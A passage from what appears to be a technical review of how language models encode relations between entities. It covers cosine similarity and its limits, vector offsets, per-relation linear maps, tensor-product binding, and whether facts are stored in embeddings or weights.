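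Tversky's only evidence against the triangle inequality was an example based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all. Tversky conceded that such examples don't necessarily refute the inequality. Suppose people rate the three dissimilarities as 1, 1 and 5. These ratings violate the inequality because 5 is more than 1 + 1. But adding 3 to each rating gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it, and this change is allowed because a rating scale has no natural zero.

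His alternative, the *contrast model*, describes each object as a set of features. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. Say North Korea and China share three equally prominent features, and people can name one more for North Korea and five more for China. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and that of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The model gives different results because the features of whichever country comes first count for more.

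One reply to Tversky keeps a symmetric similarity s and adds a separate term for each object. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky reviewed such a model in 1991:

$$p(i,j) = F\big(s(i,j) + r_i + c_j\big)$$

Here F is an increasing function, r depends only on the first object, and c depends only on the second. If China has a large c, other things will seem more similar to China than China seems to them, and this requires no change in the geometry.

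Co-occurrence statistics can produce the same kind of asymmetry. If "Pyongyang" occurs in 100 texts, "Korea" in 10,000, and both in 80, then "Korea" appears in 80% of the texts with "Pyongyang", but "Pyongyang" appears in only 0.8% of those with "Korea". Using vectors from BERT, an early Google language model, *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) found that an asymmetric measure correlated with human word associations, while cosine failed to capture how the words were related. Word2vec can also score a pair differently in each direction, because each word has one vector as predictor and another as neighbour.

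Tversky's point about symmetry seems to count against using cosine to measure relations, but it doesn't show that vectors can't represent them. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) goes further and concludes that geometric constraints prevent any universal embedding from capturing the essence of language. That doesn't follow if a model can compute a relation's direction and type from the vectors by means other than cosine.

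The replies about the triangle inequality are less satisfying. Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that people compare objects only on shared dimensions, such as communism for Cuba and Russia. Nosofsky's own model lets attention to each dimension vary. In *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments* (2017), Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues object that neither account predicts in advance which dimensions people will use.

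Yearsley and colleagues also turned the inequality into something testable. They assumed, following the psychologist Roger Shepard, that similarity equals e^(−distance), which gives

$$\mathrm{Sim}(A,C) \ge \mathrm{Sim}(A,B)\cdot \mathrm{Sim}(B,C)$$

They recruited 431 people online, who rated pairs from either 19 triplets of countries or 21 triplets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. They report that people can violate the inequality, but this result depends on Shepard's formula and on treating a 1–9 rating as a linear scale.

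Vectors can represent Tversky's example with cosine as the measure of similarity. If the vectors for Jamaica and Russia are at a right angle and Cuba's is halfway between them, Cuba has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and Jamaica and Russia have a cosine of 0. Yearsley and colleagues favour a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory, which in this simple case uses the squared cosines, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These values violate Yearsley and colleagues' inequality because 0 is less than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

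The debate continues. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* (Kaushik and Thompson, 2024) describes such violations as difficult for geometric models to capture, and *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) puts the contrast model into a form that a neural network can learn.

### When the cosine itself misleads

A high cosine may not even mean that two vectors are unusually similar. Vectors in a model can crowd into a narrow cone, which researchers call *anisotropy*. Suppose every vector is the sum of the same common part m and an individual part x, and the individual parts are perpendicular to m and to one another. The cosine between any two vectors is then

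$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert x \rVert^2}$$

Suppose each entity's vector is the sum of a shared vector m and its own vector x, all at right angles to one another. If m is three times as long as each x, every pair of entities has a cosine similarity of 0.9, even unrelated pairs. Subtracting the average vector removes m and reduces the cosines to 0.

A single large dimension can have much the same effect. Two vectors of 1,000 random entries, each +1 or −1, have a cosine near 0. Setting one entry to 100 in both raises the cosine to about 0.91, even though the other 999 entries are still unrelated. If that entry is instead 100 in about half the vectors and −100 in the rest, the cosine of two vectors is about 0.91 when the signs match and about −0.91 when they differ. Subtracting the average no longer helps, because that entry averages about 0, but dividing each entry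 by its typical size still helps.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) cites Ethayarajh's finding that dominant directions strongly influence the cosines between hidden states. Cain treats whitening, described in the previous section, as one way to remove this anisotropy. Cowley and colleagues speculate that anisotropy may result from the many relations that a model's vectors have to reflect, but they didn't test this.

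When even loosely related vectors have a high cosine, the differences that reflect how entities are related can be small. Cowley and colleagues built vectors for six roles in each of five professions, such as doctor, patient and clinic in medicine. At layer 10, vectors for the same role in medicine and law (doctor and lawyer, for example) had an average cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for different roles, such as doctor and law firm. A cosine of 0.8 between two of these vectors is therefore very weak evidence of how they correspond.

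The previous section showed that output vectors can be stretched without changing a model's predictions. Steck and colleagues found that the same is true of models that recommend items to users based on the dot product of a user's vector and an item's. For example, two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first entry of every film's vector and dividing the first entry of every user's vector by three leaves the dot products between users and films unchanged, but it moves the two films to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the films' first entries by three and tripling the users' instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

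Whether training leaves this choice open depends on how it penalises large numbers. Let X be the table of which users chose which items, XA the user vectors, and B the item vectors. Steck and colleagues compared two quantities that training can minimise:

$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2$$

$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \big( \lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 \big)$$

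Rescaling A and reversing the change in B leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged, so the formula that penalises the product doesn't determine the scale. When there are as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items 0. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and the cosines varied greatly with the choice of scale. Penalising the user and item vectors separately gives unique cosines, but the researchers leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

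Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training is at fault. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling generally breaks that requirement, which removes the arbitrary choice of scale. Normalising after training doesn't help because it leaves cosines unchanged. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 both before and after they are shortened to length 1. Bouhsine's remedy suits models trained to compare sentences, many of which already normalise their vectors during training. He concedes that deep networks can have hidden scaling choices at every layer. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they proved their result only for linear models.

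Cain tested the idea on small networks that classify images. He multiplied the hidden states by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer's weights to cancel the effect. In a network for handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same while cosines changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either list) of 0.72, equivalent to replacing one or two of the ten. In a network for colour photographs, cosines changed by only 0.05 on average, and the overlap was about the same.

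These experiments don't carry over exactly to a transformer's middle layers. Most transformers rescale a hidden state according to its overall size before a layer uses it, and an arbitrary stretch would change that size. A trained model also has one definite set of vectors, and moving a vector without adjusting the weights can change the output. Even so, we can't treat a particular cosine as a fact about meaning.

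### Near neighbours and distant ones

Cosine seems more trustworthy over short distances. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied concepts with a known distance between their values, such as dates, which are a certain number of days apart. They assumed that, for values z and z′ that are close together, the cosine depends only on their distance d:

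$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

Here φ(z) is the vector for z, and g falls as the distance grows from zero. Lengths measured along the curve of vectors are then provably proportional to distances between the values, however the curve bends. Adding up short steps along the curve gives the right length, but the straight-line distance between two vectors doesn't if the curve bends between them.

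The researchers measured the route between two vectors by linking each vector to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route. For dates in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, these route lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The cosines between the vectors didn't follow the number of days consistently over long distances.

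In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 lay in almost perfect order along a curve, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues first compared route length along the curve with ordinary differences in years, which did not fit. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), the correlation with route length reached 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Because they adopted this scale after the first had failed, the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. For the dates, they also had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions first, and the dimensions they dropped contained clear structure too.

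Closeness can therefore encode a graded relation, at least among entities of the same type. Even then, it shows only how far apart two dates are, not which comes first.

### Matching without being close

Cowley and colleagues looked for relations between things of different types, such as boiling water and 100 °C. They asked whether a model arranges words for water in the same pattern as temperatures, even if the two groups are far apart. In 1970, the psychologists Shepard and Chipman called this kind of match a *second-order isomorphism*. They argued that the mental representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, though it needn't be square itself.

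Suppose two shifts between water words in a four-dimensional space are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and the matching shifts between temperatures are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The two shifts in each group are 45 degrees apart, so the arrangements match perfectly, even though every water shift is at a right angle to every temperature shift.

Cowley and colleagues tested for such a match in gemma-2-2b-it as follows:

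1. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 18 water words and for every degree from −20 to 110 °C, using 72 prompts per concept. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts contained no water words.
2. They put the water words on three ladders from colder to warmer, one of which runs from "icy water" to "boiling water". Subtracting vectors within each ladder gave 49 shifts.
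3. They paired each shift with its counterpart among the temperatures. For example, the shift from icy to boiling water goes with the shift from 1 to 100 °C.
4. They calculated the cosine distance between every two water shifts, which makes 1,176 distances, and did the same for the temperature shifts.
5. They measured how well the two lists agree with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the distances in the same order.

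At layer 10, the agreement was 0.62. To check how much of this could be chance, they used a *permutation test*. They shuffled which water word belongs to which temperature, rebuilt the shifts, and recalculated the agreement, repeating this 5,000 times. The shuffled agreement averaged 0.31 rather than 0, because two shifts that share an endpoint tend to be similar whatever the labels are. The agreement exceeded 0.41 in 5% of shuffles, and the probability of reaching 0.62 by chance was at most 0.0002. Fahrenheit temperatures also gave 0.62, and the agreement was above chance at all nine layers they tested.

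The matching shifts pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a mean cosine of 0.07. Shared features don't explain the agreement either. Cowley and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found that "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features.

The next test used three metaphors, including the idea that argument is war, with words such as "attack" and "criticise". The arrangements matched for war and argument and for size and importance, although the average cosine between the two sides was only 0.37–0.64. For food and ideas, the match at layer 10 was not statistically significant without one pair, "swallow" and "accept". Matching shifts had somewhat higher cosines than for temperature, averaging up to 0.25, which is above chance but indicates only a little shared direction.

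The professions were much closer together, with cosines of 0.70–0.78, but only two of the ten pairs passed the permutation test. The other eight pairs may still have similar arrangements. Six roles allow only 720 ways to shuffle the labels, and shuffled labels also gave high values, so even the agreement of 0.84 between medicine and law wasn't significant.

The temperature result also held in two larger models, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3, each with 32 billion parameters. Its main weakness is that many of the temperature vectors were poor at making the model mention the intended temperature, so they may not represent it well. But removing the weakest vectors didn't change the conclusion.

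Cowley and colleagues say they haven't shown that the models use these arrangements to answer questions. If the models do, moving one entity towards another could be the wrong way to strengthen their relation. Moving "boiling water" towards "100 °C" would change its position relative to the six other words on its ladder, and might make the two arrangements less alike.

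## How does a model encode one particular relation between two entities?

The cosine similarity between two entities' vectors doesn't show whether one "is the capital of" or "is a city in" the other, but a language model can usually answer questions about both relations. The model must therefore store a relation's type and direction in some other way. The oldest proposal is that each relation is a fixed offset from one entity's vector to the other's.

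### The same step for every pair

Suppose Greece is at (1, 0), Athens at (1, 1), China at (4, 0) and Beijing at (4.1, 0.9). The step from Greece to Athens, called an *offset*, is (0, 1). Adding it to China gives (4, 1), and the nearest city is Beijing. The four points form a rough parallelogram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this idea as a theory of human analogies in 1973, before word2vec's king − man + woman, using problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?"

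Bordes and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, TransE, in 2013. Its data are triples of a subject s, a relation r and an object o, such as (Greece, has capital, Athens). Every entity and every relation gets a vector, and training makes

$$\lVert s + r - o \rVert$$

small for true triples and larger for false ones. Unlike cosine, an offset has a type, because each relation has its own vector, and a direction, because going from Athens to Greece requires −r.

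A model can pass the usual analogy test without using the offset. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier criticisms of the test. Linzen (2016) pointed out that the sum often lies closest to one of the three input words, and that the expected answer comes first only because the test excludes those words. Rogers and colleagues (2017) added that the similarity among the input words predicts the answers better than the relation does. For example, suppose "queen" is 1 away from "king" and the step from "man" to "woman" is only 0.3 long. Adding that step to "king" gives a point 0.3 from "king" and at least 0.7 from "queen", but the test still counts "queen" as a success if it is the nearest remaining word. A program that ignored "man" and "woman" and returned the nearest neighbour of "king" would do just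 as well, so the test may be measuring proximity.

People may use such shortcuts too. Peterson and colleagues found in 2020 that simple similarity rules accounted for people's answers to analogy problems better than parallelograms did. Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked 390 people to rate the human and model answers on a seven-point scale. Answers from five of the six models scored higher than the human answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. The models' answers also formed better parallelograms in GloVe, a separate set of word embeddings. But the models' advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers, because it came from less common human answers that were poor. The study supports the parallelogram as a description of good analogies, but it doesn't show that language models find them by adding offsets, because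 the vectors came from GloVe rather than the models.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested offsets inside a model, Llama-2-7b. They suspected that a word's hidden state contains much that has nothing to do with its meaning, such as its spelling, and that this interferes with the arithmetic. To filter it out, they used the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. Some heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and others copy its exact tokens. The procedure was as follows:

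1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and record the hidden state h of its last token.
2. For each of the 80 heads that are best at copying meanings, multiply its output matrix O by its value matrix V. The product determines what the head would copy from a hidden state.
3. Add up the 80 products to get one matrix L, the "concept lens", and replace every h with Lh.
4. Calculate Athens − Greece + China with the transformed vectors, and check whether Beijing is the nearest of all the words in the task.

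The best accuracy for capitals was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% with the concept lens, which was about as good as the model's own answers after five examples. Using all attention heads instead was worse for most tasks. Accuracy held up when the researchers reduced L to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions, so the useful information needed few dimensions. For changes of spelling, such as code to coding, the heads that copy tokens worked better, raising accuracy from around 30% to around 80%.

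Vector arithmetic can work for a researcher even if the model doesn't do the same arithmetic. However, Feucht and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which the model itself seems to add something like an offset. Some later layers of GPT2-Medium produce a vector that makes the model output "Warsaw" when added to the vector for Poland.

### What an offset can't represent

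Some relations don't fit a constant offset, however well a model is trained. "Is the opposite of" is symmetric: if a is the opposite of b, then b is the opposite of a. An offset r would have to satisfy

$$a + r = b \quad\text{and}\quad b + r = a$$

Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and a = b. "Possible" and "impossible" would need the same vector.

Many-to-one relations have a similar problem. If a₁ and a₂ both have the object b, then

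$$a_1 + r = b = a_2 + r$$

and therefore a₁ = a₂. With "lives in" as an offset, everyone who lives in France would have to be at the same point. The same argument in reverse applies to one-to-many relations, where one subject's objects would all have to coincide.

Real vectors only need to fit approximately, which weakens these conclusions a little. If each equation can be off by a distance of at most ε, subtracting one from the other shows that a and b are at most ε apart in the symmetric case, and that a₁ and a₂ are at most 2ε apart in the many-to-one case. An offset can therefore represent "lives in" only for people whose vectors are close together compared with the distances between country vectors. Feucht and colleagues expected both kinds of failure, and their arithmetic did poorly on opposites and on tasks such as finding a word's first letter, for which every word beginning with R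 would need the same vector.

A lens relaxes the many-to-one limit much further. If the equation only has to hold after multiplication by L, then two people who live in the same place only need to satisfy La₁ = La₂, and they can differ in everything that L discards. L must then keep where people live and discard most other information the model stores about them, so each relation would need its own matrix.

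### A matrix for each relation

Paccanaro and Hinton proposed around 2000 to represent each relation as a matrix W that turns the subject's vector into the object's. A matrix can handle both problem cases. Suppose "possible" is at (1, 2) and "impossible" at (−1, 2). The matrix that flips the sign of the first entry turns each into the other. If Ann is at (1, 5), Bob is at (1, −3), and the first entry says where they live, a matrix that sets the second entry to zero sends both to (1, 0), though they are 8 apart. (One-to-many relations remain awkward, because a matrix gives one output per input.)

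Hernandez and colleagues applied this idea to modern language models in 2023. A language model computes the object from the subject through many nonlinear layers, but any smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. For example, x² is close to 9 + 6(x − 3) when x is near 3. At x = 3.1 the values are 9.61 and 9.6, while at x = 5 they are 25 and 21. For functions of vectors, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope 6. It records how each entry of the output responds to a small change in each entry of the input.

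Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and f(s) the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The method calculates the Jacobian J_i at several example subjects s_i, typically eight, and averages:

$$f(s) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[\,f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i\,]$$

The number β makes up for the approximation's tendency to give much the same object for every subject. The approximation is scored on *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same top token as the model, whether or not that token is correct.

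Faithfulness varies enormously between relations. In OLMo-3-7B, a model with fully public training data, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found 87.5% for the capitals of countries but 7.5% for people's fathers. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, removed parts of the formula to see what each contributes. They used GPT-J, an older open model:

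| Approximation | 14 relations between word forms | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix only, Ws | 90% | 40% |
| Matrix and constant, βWs + b | 95% | 61% |

Relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, hardly need the constant, and adding a constant to s without a matrix failed to reproduce them. Offsets did work for "code" and "coding", but that experiment multiplied every vector by a matrix first. In a test of the typical colours of things, run on Llama-7b in several languages, the constant alone was faithful in 45% of cases, the matrix alone in 19%, and both together in 70%.

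Rohweder and colleagues separated the formula's constant b, which is the same for every subject, from its subject term βWs, and then combined the constant from one relation's formula with the subject term from another's. They tested 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and for which the model knew both cities. The formula for capitals found 12 of the capitals, and it still found 12 when they replaced its subject term with the one from the formula for largest cities. The constant alone found none. The constant thus seems to encode the relation, and the subject term what the model associates with the subject. The reverse swap worked less well, finding 8 largest cities instead of 12, and 22 countries is a small sample.

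In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether each relation's linear map is specific to that relation by applying it to the subjects of every other relation. The three maps for the gender typically associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were practically interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation map even scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Maps that output a country were also largely interchangeable, whether the subject was a city or a landmark. Christ and colleagues concluded that these maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, and don't encode particular relations.

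The overlap makes the maps easy to compress. Christ and colleagues replaced the 47 matrices for GPT-J, which contain about 788 million numbers, with a shared structure of under one million numbers that fitted the facts better. The structure could also produce maps for new relations, but only if the training data included a very similar relation. The exception was arithmetic, where it reached 96% on unseen relations such as "plus 6".

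A mapping that finds the country associated with Paris may have little to do with capitals. "Is the capital of" and "is a city in" both link Paris to France, so finding France doesn't show which relation the model has stored.

Rohweder and colleagues asked why some relations fit a linear map and others don't. They put each subject in the neutral phrase "… is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, and measured how strongly the subject's hidden state pointed towards the answer. Across 28 relations, this strength correlated with the linear map's faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. A relation seems to fit a linear map largely when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. For example, countries are closely associated with their capitals, but few people are known for who their father is. This explanation fits an earlier finding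 by Merullo and colleagues that the maps are more faithful when subject and object often occur together in the training text.

Faithfulness is an imperfect measure, though. With only two possible answers, a map for the gender of names can score well even if gender isn't prominent in the name's vector. The method also checks only the first token of the answer. When asked where 91 people studied, OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of them, which an approximation can match without identifying a single university. A low score doesn't prove that a relation is nonlinear either, although the evidence for this comes from questions about whole sentences. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on the model's answer probabilities instead of calculating Jacobians. The probe could predict how two models would classify a sentence's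 tense, whereas the Jacobian method couldn't.

If a linear map is roughly right, moving the subject by δ should change the output by about βWδ. The effect on the relation then depends on Wδ rather than on the distance moved or the distance to the object. A large move should make no difference if Wδ is zero, and a small one can change the answer if it points in a direction that W amplifies.

### Who did what to whom

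Offsets and maps describe facts that a model has learned about an entity. A sentence can also state a new relation, and the model then has to represent which entity plays which role. Suppose the hidden state for "the dog bites the man" were the sum of the vectors for dog, bites and man. "The man bites the dog" would have the same sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter, so later layers could not use it to determine who was bitten.

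One could add different vectors for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten". But then every combination of a word and a position in the sentence would need its own vector, and nothing would connect the two dogs. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, favour an older solution, the *tensor product representation*. Each content word, or *filler*, has a vector f, each position, or *role*, has a vector r, and a sentence is a sum of products:

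$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Let dog be (1, 0) and man (0, 1), and let the role of biter be (1, 0) and the role of bitten (0, 1). The two sentences then become

$$\text{dog bites man: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{man bites dog: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either table by the vector for biter returns the table's first column, which is the vector for the dog in one table and for the man in the other. This works for any linearly independent role vectors, if one multiplies by suitably chosen vectors.

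Zhang and McCoy fitted representations of this kind, passed through a further linear map, to the hidden states of several models. They first trained small networks to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. When they replaced a network's hidden state with the fitted one, the network still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. They then used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The fitted representations explained over 90% of the variance in the hidden states of models that specialise in encoding text, but somewhat over 60% in three ordinary language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. All the sentences had the same structure, and the researchers chose the roles themselves, so more varied text could be harder to fit.

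Binding also explains why offsets work as well as they do. If two sentences differ only in their subject, all the other products cancel when we subtract one from the other, leaving

$$(f_{\text{chef}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}$$

Replacing the actor with the chef as the subject of a sentence changes the sentence's vector by the same offset, whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, a text-encoding model, such offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another. Replacing the actor with the chef as the object requires a different offset, because each offset represents a substitution in one role.

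### An entity as the sum of its answers

The same kind of binding can store facts about an entity. The entity's vector would be a sum of its attributes, each bound to its corresponding relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) works out how a transformer could use such vectors and checks whether training produces them.

In their setting, there are N subjects and R relations, and every relation assigns each subject a different attribute from a shared pool of N. The assignments are random, so nothing about a subject can help a model guess, and it has to memorise all N × R facts. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer can do this with vectors of 6R log N + 1 dimensions. Each doubling of the number of subjects therefore adds the same number of dimensions. (The total number of parameters isn't smaller than in other schemes,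 because every subject needs its own vector. The facts just move into the embedding table.)

For example, suppose the code for London is (1, 0, 1) and the code for mathematician is (0, 1, 1). Ada, a mathematician born in London, gets the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), with a block of three entries for each relation. To retrieve her occupation, attention adds a vector with −2 in each entry of the birthplace block and 0 elsewhere, which gives (−1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1). The small network that follows attention in each layer then sets negative numbers to zero. This leaves only the code for mathematician, which the model can match with the right output. The network selects the occupation from Ada's vector and stores no facts about her.

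In such a model, if attribute codes all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, two subjects that share m of their R attributes have a cosine similarity of m/R. With 16 relations, a cosine of 0.25 means that two subjects share four attributes, but it doesn't show which four. Moving Ada halfway towards Ben, a chemist from Paris, would leave her halfway between two cities and between two occupations. Bringing them closer in occupation alone would require moving her only within the occupation block.

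Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations and vectors of 32 to 768 dimensions. Some models learned the subjects' embeddings, while others kept them frozen at random values. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise every fact, even with 16 relations (65,536 facts). With frozen embeddings, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. Another experiment used eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With learned embeddings, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as predicted. With frozen embeddings and a selector network of fixed size, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

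Four tests suggest that the trained models work much like the construction:

1. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map W_r from the subject's embedding to its attribute, and tried it on other subjects. With learned embeddings and enough dimensions, the maps were almost always right. With frozen embeddings, they did no better than chance.
2. They changed one attribute of a subject from a to a′ by adding the smallest vector that makes the change according to W_r, which is

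$$\delta = W_r^{+}(a' - a)$$

where W_r⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that may not have one. They measured how often the model gave the new answer (A) and how often its answers about other relations stayed the same (C), and combined the two as √(AC). This score was high whenever the model had enough dimensions. The cleanest edits left out the directions in which W_r was weakest, because these mostly added noise.
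3. They froze the whole network, invented new random facts, and used the maps to calculate a new embedding for each subject. The network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly without any training. A network that had stored the old facts in its weights would have been at chance.
4. They gave models too few dimensions and examined their mistakes.

The fourth test is the most informative about proximity. If the blocks have to share dimensions, the selector should let through a mixture of the subject's attributes. For 16 relations, the results were:

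| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors with the right subject but the wrong relation | Errors with a nearby subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Random guessing | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% |

When models with learned embeddings of 24 to 48 dimensions answered wrongly, 78–84% of their answers were attributes of the right subject but for a different relation, as if they had given Ada's place of death when asked for her birthplace. At 48 dimensions, the model put 36% of its probability on the correct attribute and 34% on the same subject's other attributes. When it was wrong, the correct attribute typically ranked third of 4,096. Models with frozen embeddings made far fewer such errors at similar accuracy. Confusing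 a subject with one of its ten nearest neighbours was rare in every model, although models with learned embeddings did so about ten times as often as expected by chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues compare the errors to language models' hallucinations, giving the example of confusing one capital city with another. That example doesn't fit very well, because answering "Madrid" for France's capital looks more like confusion with a neighbour, which was the rare kind of error here. Answering "Lyon" might instead be the right subject with the wrong relation. The researchers leave testing the comparison in pretrained models to future work.

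Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are much harder to answer this way. A model could answer a chain of k relations in one go by storing the answer to every possible chain in the subject's vector, but with R relations there are R^k chains, or 65,536 for four steps and 16 relations. Or it could look up each fact in its weights, which requires a width proportional to N × R. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model can't avoid this trade-off unless it writes down the intermediate answers. Once it has written the wife's name, it can start from her embedding and look up her mother, so each step is as easy as a single question. In their experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote down each step were almost always right, even with four steps and 16 relations. Without the written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer and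 the number of relations grew.

### Are facts in the positions or in the weights?

The more usual account is that a model's weights store facts as pairs of keys and values. If k_i is a vector that represents a subject and a relation, and v_i represents the answer, a single matrix can store many pairs as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

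The second formula assumes that the keys have length 1. If the keys are also nearly at right angles to each other, the sum on the right is small, and presenting the key k_j returns roughly v_j. Researchers call this an *associative memory*. Nichani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer with random, fixed embeddings can store facts this way, and that the number it can store is proportional to its number of parameters. Methods for editing facts, such as ROME (see a later section), treat the small networks in a transformer's middle layers as similar memories.

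Both accounts allow closeness to affect a model's answers, but for different reasons. In an associative memory, closeness only causes interference. If two keys have a cosine of 0.5, each returns its own answer plus half of the other's, so it's best to keep all keys far apart, even when their subjects are closely related. If facts are instead stored in the subjects' positions, related subjects should have similar vectors because they share attributes.

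When the embeddings are free to change, training small transformers seems to store relations in the positions of the entities' embeddings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). Their models developed embeddings that reflected the network of stored relations, and related entities had correlated vectors, though they couldn't fully explain why. Ravfogel and colleagues used random facts in which no two subjects share an answer to the same question, so there was no wider pattern to reflect. The facts still ended up in the embeddings, which suggests that this kind of storage doesn't depend on entities being related in some sensible way.

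The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the hidden state of the subject's last token. They used 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them. The score was the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank, so a token that always ranked second would score 0.5. At the best layer, the score ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. Claude, another language model, had compiled the facts, so the researchers repeated the test on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. In three models, the correct token ranked first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

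These results are correlational. The probes can read the answers from the hidden states, but nobody swapped an attribute in these models to check that the others stayed the same, a test that was done on the small transformers. Ravfogel and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. For people, the probes scored 0.44 on the embeddings but 0.69 at the best layer, which across the models was usually 50–80% of the way through. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that early and middle layers look up an entity's attributes in the weights and add them to its hidden state, and that later layers select the one needed to answer the question. That would make sense for names of several tokens, which have no single embedding to store facts in. If so, moving an entity's vector before the lookup could change which facts the model retrieves,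 while moving it afterwards could change the retrieved facts themselves.

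## What happened when word vectors were pulled together or pushed apart?

Researchers began moving word vectors on purpose in about 2014, to make fixed word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe more useful. They changed the table of vectors, gave it to another program, and looked at what that program did differently. Language models compute a new hidden state for every context, so the results may not hold for them. But some of the problems with fixed embeddings reappeared in larger models.

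### Pulling related words together

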